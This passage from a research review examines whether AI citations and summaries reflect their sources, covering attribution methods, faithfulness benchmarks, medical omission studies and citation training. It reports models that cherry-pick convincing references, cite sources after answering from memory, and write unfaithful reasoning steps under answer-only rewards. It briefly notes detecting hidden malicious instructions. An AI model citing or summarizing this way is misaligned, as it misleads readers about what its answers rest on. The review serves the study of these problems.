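Abbas and colleagues also found that support checkers could not identify which answers came from the model's memory. They explain that a model working from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it remembers. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it does not explain their result, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered numbers. A strong checker should have detected the contradiction, so the failure partly reflects the small entailment models they used as checkers.

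### Removing parts of the input

Another approach is to remove text and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this sentence by sentence. Their program repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences from the input and records the probability *p* of the original statement each time. It then fits a simple equation:

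log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, *d* is the number of sentences, and *b* is a constant. The weight *wᵢ* estimates how much sentence *i* contributes to the statement. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

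ContextCite's weights come from measuring the model's behavior, whereas a citation is the model's own statement about its source. If the model misreads a sentence, a support checker finds only that nothing supports the claim, while ContextCite can find the misread sentence. It also detected malicious instructions hidden in a document, ranking them as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

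This method is less suited to detecting when a model answers from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected it to attribute a statement from memory to no part of the input. But when Abbas and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at distinguishing remembered answers from those based on the passages. Their explanation is that removing a passage takes away support for an answer without forcing the model to choose between two answers. If another passage contains the same fact, or the model remembers it, the answer's probability may hardly change.

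### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the internal cause of citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence with a similar structure. They then used activation patching, copying internal signals from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measuring how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation.

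Copying the signals at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both. The model seems to mark a name in the question if the document also contains it, and this mark affects the later decision to cite. The signals at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

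Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations but barely changed the share of correct answers. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering.

That is plausible, but they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still overlap. Matching names may also have worked unusually well here, because the irrelevant documents were apparently about other subjects. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The main experiments also had one document per question, so they show how the model decides whether to cite rather than how it chooses between passages. Still, the results fit the planting test well, because superficial matches strongly influenced citations in both.

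Other work suggests that models often use memory and the source together. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured attention and feed-forward layers in two small Llama models as they cited. Attention carries information from the documents, while the feed-forward layers store much of a model's knowledge. The feed-forward layers were more active for supported citations than for unsupported ones. Their activity is only an indirect sign of memory use, but the result is evidence against the simple view that bad citations come from relying too much on memory.

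Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared models' internal signals with and without a document. The difference predicted fairly well whether the document came from the period covered by the training data. They stress that this cannot show where any particular answer came from, because a model that saw a document in training may or may not recall it.

### Small models and large systems

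Apart from Command R+, which dates from 2024, all these models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer, so it is hard to say what the results imply for the leading models of late 2026. Larger models remember more, so they have more opportunity to answer without the source. But they may also be better at noticing a conflict and telling the user, as the largest Qwen model often did.

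Planting words and changing facts require only control over the passages, so outside researchers could run both tests on leading models. ContextCite requires the model's probabilities, and activation patching requires access to its internal signals, which often only the developer has.

For larger systems, researchers have mostly traced matching content. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced sentences in research reports back through the notes passed between agents. One of the systems used GPT-5 to assemble the final report. Their method can show that a sentence matches a note that had no citation, which is a useful clue to the sentence's origin. But it tests whether the note supports the sentence, not whether the note caused the model to write it.

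### Whether readers need more than support

A reader checking a single claim usually needs to know only that the cited source supports it. People often remember a fact and look up a source afterwards, which is acceptable if the source confirms the fact. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls sources that support a statement corroborative and sources that influenced the model contributive. It argues that some uses require both. A lawyer drafting a document with AI needs sources confirming that the document follows local law, but may also need to know which earlier documents the model borrowed from.

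Whether a model used the source it cites matters more when sources change or disagree. Suppose a hospital lowers the recommended dose of a drug in its guidelines. An assistant that answers from memory may give the old dose and link to the new guideline, and a nurse who trusts the link will not notice the error. On a disputed question, a model may choose an answer first and then cite only the passages that agree with it. Every citation would pass a check that the source supports the claim, but the reader would not learn that other retrieved passages disagreed.

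Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should say so or omit the citation. Omitting a correct link seems a mistake, because it makes the answer harder to check. It would be better to keep the link and label it as a source that confirms the answer rather than one the model used. However, developers can't yet apply such labels reliably. When Abbas and colleagues used their best detector to flag answers from memory, more than half of its flags were wrong. A hospital could still test its assistant by changing doses in copies of its guidelines and checking whether the answers change.

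## Whether a summary keeps what the source says

A summary can mislead even when its source supports every sentence in it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on Korean court work, includes a ruling about a contract signed by someone with low cognitive functioning. One summary correctly reports that the contract was void because the signer could not make such a decision. It leaves out the Supreme Court's explanation of why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the signer understood, which a lawyer would need to apply the ruling to another case. The expert who labeled the example rejected the summary, but the small model Qwen3.5-9B accepted it.

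Support checkers test whether the source supports each sentence in a summary. But Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check.

### Five kinds of error

The invented summaries below all describe this sentence from earlier: "In a trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks."

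| Error | Definition | Invented summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary conflicts with the source. | "In a trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug raised systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks." |
| Unsupported addition | The summary adds something that does not follow from the source. | "In a trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over eight weeks without serious side effects." |
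| Omission | The summary leaves out something the reader needs. | "In an eight-week trial of 120 adults under 65, the drug lowered systolic pressure." |
| Overgeneralization | The summary states a finding more broadly than the source does. | "The drug lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in adults." |
| Changed emphasis | The summary keeps the facts but gives them a different weight. | "The trial lasted only eight weeks and included just 120 people, all of them under 65. The drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg." |

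A good checker should catch the first two errors. It will pass the third summary, although a reader who doesn't know the size of the effect may imagine a much larger one. It will also pass the last, which contains every fact in the source but reads like a criticism of the trial. The overgeneralized summary is the borderline case discussed earlier.

Contradictions now seem to be rare, at least in summaries of technical papers. In *SciZoom* (2026), which covers machine learning research, an automated check found contradictions in at most 0.4% of cases for any model. Two annotators also compared 223 model-written statements about papers' contributions with the papers, and rated 91.7% fully supported and the rest partly supported.

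### Earlier measures

Early measures compared a summary with one a person had written. ROUGE, from 2004, counts the words and phrases they share, so writing "raised" instead of "lowered" reduces a summary's score very little.

Later measures compared the summary with the source. In question-answering measures such as QAGS (2020), a program writes questions based on the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and compares the answers. If the summary gave the fall in pressure as 9 mmHg, the two answers would differ. Writing the questions from the source instead can reveal omissions, because the program can't use the summary to answer a question about a fact it leaves out. BLANC (2020) also tests for missing content. It hides parts of the source and measures how much the summary helps a language model fill them in, as *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in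 Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) explains.

SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses an entailment model. In its simplest version, the score of a summary with *n* sentences is

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ),

where *e* is the model's estimate of how strongly source sentence *dᵢ* supports summary sentence *sⱼ*. The program finds the best supporting sentence for each sentence of the summary and averages the results. A correct sentence that combines two parts of the source can score badly, while a summary that copies one trivial sentence scores almost perfectly.

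### The Vectara leaderboard and FaithBench

The software company Vectara runs a widely cited leaderboard of how often models make things up when they summarize. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives an article and instructions to summarize it using only the information in it, in no more than 20% of its length.
2. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, gives the summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
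3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fall below 0.5. Refusals don't count toward it, but Vectara reports them separately.

The current version, from late 2025, uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word pieces). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for long or complex articles. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

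The rate counts contradictions and unsupported additions but not omissions or changes in emphasis. A model that copied one sentence from every article would score extremely well. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers spot this, but length doesn't show whether a summary contains the important points. The ranking also depends on a single detection model that Vectara sells.

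FaithBench tests such detection models on hard cases. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it consists of 75 articles from Vectara's earlier leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. Its makers chose articles on which detection models often disagreed, so its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary summaries.

FaithBench's human annotators did not treat every addition as a fault. They labeled an addition "benign" if it was true or sensible and a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination. The correct year of the London election, in the summary described earlier, might well count as benign. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that this distinction matters when researchers compare models with people, because human writers more often add outside facts on purpose to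 give context, while models more often invent them. A test that penalizes all additions equally is therefore unfair to the human writers.

The best LLM judge on FaithBench, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 60.8% for a small Llama model. All three judges were shown examples labeled by people. FaithBench has no label for omissions, so even a perfect score would only mean that a judge recognizes hallucinations.

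### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is a small step toward counting omissions. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The requests include summaries, questions and rewrites, and the documents cover fields such as medicine, law and finance.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge checks whether the document supports every claim in the response, except those that need no support. A judge fails any response that contains even one unsupported claim or doesn't properly address the request. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

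| Model | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The requirement to address the request is easy to meet. In one example, a user asked for the key advantages and disadvantages in a detailed report. The response failed because it said "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean" and added that it has some challenges too. A response that accurately gave half of the advantages and disadvantages would probably pass.

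The judges are also unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. Counts worked out from the published rates show that people accepted 252 and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 responses that people rejected, but also 69 that people accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected only 42, but caught just 33 of the 68. A judge that accepted everything would have found no errors, yet it would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than either model.

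On these responses, the two judges' average pass rate was 70%, compared with 79% for the human raters. The three judges from the first version of the test would have passed about 86%. The best score on the leaderboard fell from 83.6% at the 2024 launch to 74.2% a year later, and the stricter judges could easily explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also rank second and third on a test that they judge, so small differences near the top of the table mean little.

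### Overgeneralized research findings

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models keep the scope of a finding when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

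They coded a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of three things:

- **A generic statement**, which applies a finding to a whole category without saying how many or which members, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **A result in the present tense.** "The drug lowered pressure" describes a trial, while "the drug lowers pressure" describes what the drug does in general.
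- **A recommendation**, such as advice to prescribe a treatment, rather than a description of what happened.

A summary counted as overgeneralized if it contained a generalized conclusion and the original contained none. This rule misses some cases, because a summary can't count as overgeneralized if the original already had even one generalized conclusion. The table gives the results for six newer models on 100 medical abstracts, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

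| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to give a generalized conclusion. Across all the models that received the instruction, it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The finding concerns one particular wording, and a more specific instruction might work better. They recommend that developers automatically tell their models to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this.

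Their suggestion to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, has better evidence behind it. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Most people can't use this advice, because chat apps usually don't let them change the setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with people, using summaries of the same 100 medical articles written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. Those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were, and their odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times those of the human summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a generalized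 conclusion, the same ratio would mean 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the comparison sets a high standard. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse than the experts.

Some of these errors are clearly serious. Llama 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people. The original said that two specific doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Other errors are trivial. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would understand differently. Both kinds of error count equally in the percentages, which therefore overstate how often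 a summary would mislead a doctor.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralize more. Llama got much worse between versions 2 and 3.3, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Claude Opus 5's overstatements in the clinical test of quotations are newer evidence, but that test counted single claims rather than whole summaries, so it doesn't show whether overgeneralization in summaries has become less common.

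### Omissions in medical summaries

In medicine, AI summaries seem to leave out information more often than they invent it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, had ten physicians try a tool that summarizes patients' notes. The physicians' comments on 147 summaries contained 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and five reports of false information.

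One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered. Another called a patient's narrowed heart valve "moderate" when the cardiologist had written "severe". The second error is a kind of invention, and it may be more dangerous than most omissions.

The tool used a GPT-4 model from March 2023 that could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, and 27 comments were complaints about this kind of limit. The physicians also commented on whatever they happened to notice, so the counts are not error rates. Kahl and colleagues cite a more systematic study of 450 clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The relative gap is smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.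 The average error in that study had little potential for harm.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on summaries of hospital stays. Reading a whole record for each summary would take clinicians too long, so the researchers built a program to find likely omissions:

1. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes on 5,000 past hospital stays with the summaries that clinicians had written. It marked whether each sentence's content appeared in the summary.
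2. A smaller model learned from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary.
4. An LLM judge checks which of the 100 the AI summary fails to cover. These are the candidate omissions.

Two clinicians then reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had found them. Of the 250 candidates, 141 were judged to be clinically meaningful omissions by at least one clinician, and 71 by both. All but one of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

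This is good evidence that important omissions did not disappear with GPT-4, but the exact count is less certain. The clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary, so they may have missed other omissions. But each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made it look more important. The researchers also didn't mix in unimportant sentences to see whether the clinicians would reject them.

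Clinicians also leave things out of summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had clinicians rate summaries of simulated patient records, and the AI summary got a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. In some of those cases, the raters felt the clinician's summary lacked detail, and in one they found a significant omission. A hospital deciding whether to use AI summaries needs to know how often its own staff make omissions, which most studies of omission don't measure.

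### Position in a long source

A model may also choose what to include partly by where it appears in the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to the beginning, middle and end of their sources. The average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.842 for the middle and end. The difference is small and may not be a fault. Writers often put their main point first, so a good summary should often resemble the opening.

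Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the order of the material. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment* describes an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal, who gave models collections of tweets sorted by dialect. The summaries could favor whichever group came first, even though the order was arbitrary. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) applies a similar test to newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, by comparing how well they cover videos in different positions.

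Anyone who uses a model to summarize several documents at once can test whether their order affects the summary by shuffling them and asking again. If a point appears in only one of the two summaries, the model may have included it because of where it came in the input, although some variation between runs is normal.

### Which omissions matter

Every summary has to leave things out, so an omission isn't an error just because the source contains something the summary lacks. This objection applies much less to overgeneralization. A summary of a long report on blood pressure may reasonably skip the trial, but if it includes the trial's result, leaving out "under 65" changes what the result means, and keeping it takes only two words. Testers can check for such changes without deciding which of the report's findings matter most.

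For other omissions, importance depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues think some of the missing information in their study resulted from using the same prompt for everyone, since emergency physicians and family doctors need different things from a patient's record. Researchers have several ways to decide what a summary should contain:

- **Expert checklists.** *Gavel* (2026) scores summaries of legal cases on 26 items chosen by experts, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. A language model extracts each item from the AI summary and from a human one, then compares them. A fixed list misses whatever is unusual about a case, so *Gavel* also compares the facts that fall outside it.
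- **Human summaries.** The video study treats the facts in human-written summaries as the ones readers expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes scored lower on this measure despite writing fluently, apparently because its summaries were shorter and more abstract.
- **Past practice.** The program that Lin and colleagues built learns from what clinicians have usually included. It may therefore also learn what they habitually neglect.
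- **What the reader can do with the summary.** A tester can write questions that the reader should be able to answer, then try to answer them from the summary alone. Lin and colleagues describe a medical version called MED-OMIT, which weighs a missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses.

The last approach seems best when the reader has a clear task. A fact that would change the diagnosis matters even if clinicians rarely write it down. But the result also depends on how well the simulation reflects real decisions, and many summaries have no single purpose.

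Once a tester has picked the facts, a program can check whether the summary covers them. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. If the fall in pressure is changed from 4 mmHg to 9, a summary that says 4 should become much less probable, while one that gives no number should hardly be affected. This tests whether the summary depends on the fact, but someone still has to decide that the fact is important.

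Experts agree only moderately about which content is important. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians judge whether the content of 300 sentences from patients' notes appeared in clinician-written summaries, and their kappa was 0.65. When the study's two reviewers judged whether the missing content in 250 candidate omissions mattered, they disagreed on 70, which implies a kappa of only about 0.45. The candidates were probably harder to judge than ordinary sentences, because the program had already selected them as likely omissions. But if two clinicians disagree on more than a quarter of such cases, a score based on one expert's key points partly measures that expert's preferences.

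Changed emphasis is harder still to score, because no fact is missing or wrong. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) has people read a full court opinion and nine summaries of it. They rate how well each summary covers the key facts on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately judge whether it favors one side. Separate ratings make it possible to identify a summary that includes all the key facts but still favors the defendant.

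## Training models to stay faithful to their sources

Developers can change how a model handles sources during post-training by showing it examples of well-cited answers, or by scoring its own answers and training it toward the better ones. Both approaches raise citation scores, sometimes by a lot, but they mainly teach the model to agree with its sources, which are sometimes wrong.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

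In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model typed commands to search, follow links, scroll and save passages as references. It learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The references were partly meant to spare these raters from researching every claim themselves.

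The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time. These figures reflect the overall quality of the answers, so they do not show how often the references supported the claims. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if other evidence points the other way.

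DeepMind's GopherCite came closer to rewarding support itself. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite gives a short answer followed by a quotation from a page that Google Search found, and software prevents it from misquoting the page. The researchers repeated four steps several times:

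1. People compare two answers to a question. They judge whether each is a plausible reply and whether the quotation supports it, and then say which they prefer.
2. Gopher learns to imitate the answers that were both plausible and supported.
3. A smaller reward model learns to predict the raters' judgments.
4. Reinforcement learning pushes Gopher toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

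The table shows how often raters found the final answers both plausible and supported.

| Version | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation only, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

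Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the short questions. Each column covers only about 120 questions, so the margins of error are six to eight points. Still, picking the best of many answers clearly helped more than reinforcement learning did. WebGPT showed the same pattern. The drawback of picking from many answers is the extra computation, since the model has to write up to 64 for every one the user sees.

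GopherCite also used its reward model to decide when to decline a question. If even the best answer scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it declined about 30% of the questions, over 90% of its remaining short answers and over 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. WebGPT could also skip a question, but only by marking it as nonsense or controversial. A threshold is more useful because a developer can set it higher for a medical tool than for a trivia game.

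### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Gopher, without the training, had scored 21.2% for true and informative answers.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted answers like this even though they had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they noticed the problem.

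Requiring a quotation makes such errors more likely. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote in support of the true answer, while the slogan is easy to find. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because someone had written an article debunking it.

WebGPT's best model did much better on the same test, with 54% of its answers true and informative. Its raters were told to look for trustworthy references, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever pages the search returned. This may explain part of the difference, but the two systems also started from different models. WebGPT also gave some false answers, such as telling one questioner that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

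### Supervised tuning on cited answers

Human ratings are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to do without them. One is supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, the examples came from another language model, GLM-4. They produced them from 50,000 documents in four steps:

1. GLM-4 reads a document and writes a question about it and an answer.
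2. A search program finds passages in the document that resemble each sentence of the answer. GLM-4 adds citations to the relevant ones.
3. GLM-4 narrows each citation down to the sentences that support the statement.
4. A filter discards any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, since such an answer may come from the model's memory.

This left 44,600 examples, which the researchers used to tune two small open models. They tested the models on LongBench-Cite, a set of 1,000 questions in English and Chinese about long documents. GPT-4o judged the citations and gave half a point of citation recall for partial support. The main score, citation F1, combines recall R and precision P as 2PR/(P + R).

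The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.0. GPT-4o scored 65.6 and Meta's chat version of the same Llama model scored 19.7, both with only prompting. The tuned model's citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o, which made them easier to check. People who graded a sample of 150 answers ranked three models in the same order as the judge. They agreed with 75.0% of the judge's verdicts on recall and 88.8% on precision, so the tuned model's large lead over Meta's chat version is more trustworthy than its six-point lead over GPT-4o.

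GLM-4 wrote the answers in the training examples before the citations were added. The examples are therefore post-rationalized by design, as the section on reliance uses the term, although GLM-4 had access to the document when it wrote the answers. A model that imitates these examples learns to find a sentence that fits what it has just written. Such citations are useful to a reader who checks them, but the examples don't directly train the model to cite the text it relied on.

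### Preference training on pairs of citations

Preference training shows a model two answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Someone or something has to decide which is better. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, let the model's own probabilities decide, building on the idea behind ContextCite, which measures what happens when parts of the input are missing. If *r* is a statement, *C* is the whole document and *E* is the cited text, the reward for the citation is

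reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The first term is high if the model would write the statement from the cited text alone. The second is high if the model would write it without the cited text, which counts against the citation. Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 when it sees only the cited sentence and 0.02 when that sentence is missing. The reward is log(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3. For an irrelevant sentence, the two probabilities might be 0.03 and 0.19, giving a reward of about −1.8.

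To build the pairs, Chuang and colleagues had the tuned Llama model from *LongCite* answer about 2,000 questions. The model then proposed ten alternative citations for each statement, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. Both answers in a pair made the same statements, but the preferred answer had the improved citations and the rejected answer had the original ones.

The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could have learned just to cite more text. The researchers guarded against this by padding the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. On LongBench-Cite, again with GPT-4o as judge, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, though the average citation still grew from 84 to 106 tokens. When the trained model also picked the best of ten citations as it answered, it scored 79.1 with citations of 95 tokens, so length does not explain the whole gain.

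This method comes closer than most to rewarding reliance, because the reward depends on what makes the model likely to write the statement. Like ContextCite, it works less well for facts the model remembers, since good and bad citations then get similar rewards. The two answers in each pair also make the same statements, so training on them does little to discourage unsupported statements.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

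Reinforcement learning can change the statements as well as the citations, because the model writes new answers throughout training. Most recent work of this kind uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push on answer *i* depends on its advantage,

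Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *Rᵢ* is the answer's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used perhaps the simplest possible reward. They took sentences from computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, search an index of scientific papers for the cited paper. The model made eight attempts per sentence, each earning one point if it chose the paper the author had cited and zero otherwise. If two of the eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that sentence.

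Training on only 350 sentences raised how often the model chose the right paper from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 sentences from later papers. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the model's ability to recognize it improved only slightly. The model can only choose papers from the index, so it cannot invent a reference.

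The paper an author cited may not support the claim, since authors sometimes cite the wrong paper, and another paper may be just as suitable. Choi and colleagues present their score as a measure of the first step only, to be followed by a check that the chosen paper supports the claim. They did not compare GRPO with supervised tuning on successful searches, which might have worked just as well.

### A reward for depending on the documents

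Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, wanted to reward answers that depend on the retrieved documents. Their reward resembles the one in *SelfCite* but scores a whole answer rather than a citation. For a question *q*, the model receives a set of documents *D*, and labels in the training data identify those that support the right answer, *D⁺*. The program measures how much less probable the answer *y* becomes without its most important supporting document:

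E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − min log P(y | q, D without d),

where the minimum runs over the documents *d* in *D⁺*. The reward is then

R(y) = E(y) / √T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

*T* is the length of the answer in tokens, and the threshold τ removes small differences that are probably noise. Without the division by √*T*, the model soon wrote repetitive answers that ran up to the length limit. Dividing by *T* instead of √*T* stopped it from learning much.

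An answer can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong, so Tan and colleagues also tried a combined reward. They rescaled *R* to between 0 and 1 within each group, then set it to 0 for incorrect answers.

Two Qwen3 models received GRPO training after supervised tuning. The table shows their accuracy on PRGB, a test that uses placeholders so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each model was tested with and without writing out its reasoning first.

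| Reward | 8B, with reasoning | 8B, without | 30B, with reasoning | 30B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised tuning only) | 84.7% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 73.8% |
| Correct answer | 86.7% | 76.6% | 85.9% | 76.7% |
| Dependence on documents | 88.1% | 76.6% | 89.5% | 78.7% |
| Both, multiplied | 89.4% | 77.6% | 88.9% | 79.3% |

Models trained on Tan and colleagues' reward scored between zero and 3.6 points higher than models rewarded for correct answers, although the paper claims a gain of more than three points in every comparison. The combined reward beat the correctness reward in all four columns of results, which is more convincing but still modest. The test scores only the answers, so it does not show whether the models cited their documents any better.

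### When only the right answer counts

Many developers reward only correct final answers because these are easy to check. The search agents in the planted-words experiment had mostly been trained this way, and it had not clearly improved their citations. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) found that such training can make a model's reasoning less faithful.

One study examined the steps a model writes down on the way to an answer. A step counts as faithful if the passages given to the model state it or logically imply it. In the study's human-labeled test set, about half of the answers with at least one unfaithful step were still correct. The researchers deliberately favored difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use may differ, but the result shows why rewarding only the final answer does little to discourage unfaithful steps.

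Pham and colleagues then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, first rewarding only the answer and then adding a reward for faithful steps. A separate Qwen3 model, trained on labeled examples, supplied the extra reward. The table gives faithfulness scores out of 100, with a Qwen judge's score first in each cell and a Gemma judge's second.

| Model | Before GRPO | Answer reward only | With faithfulness reward |
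|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4B | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8B | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

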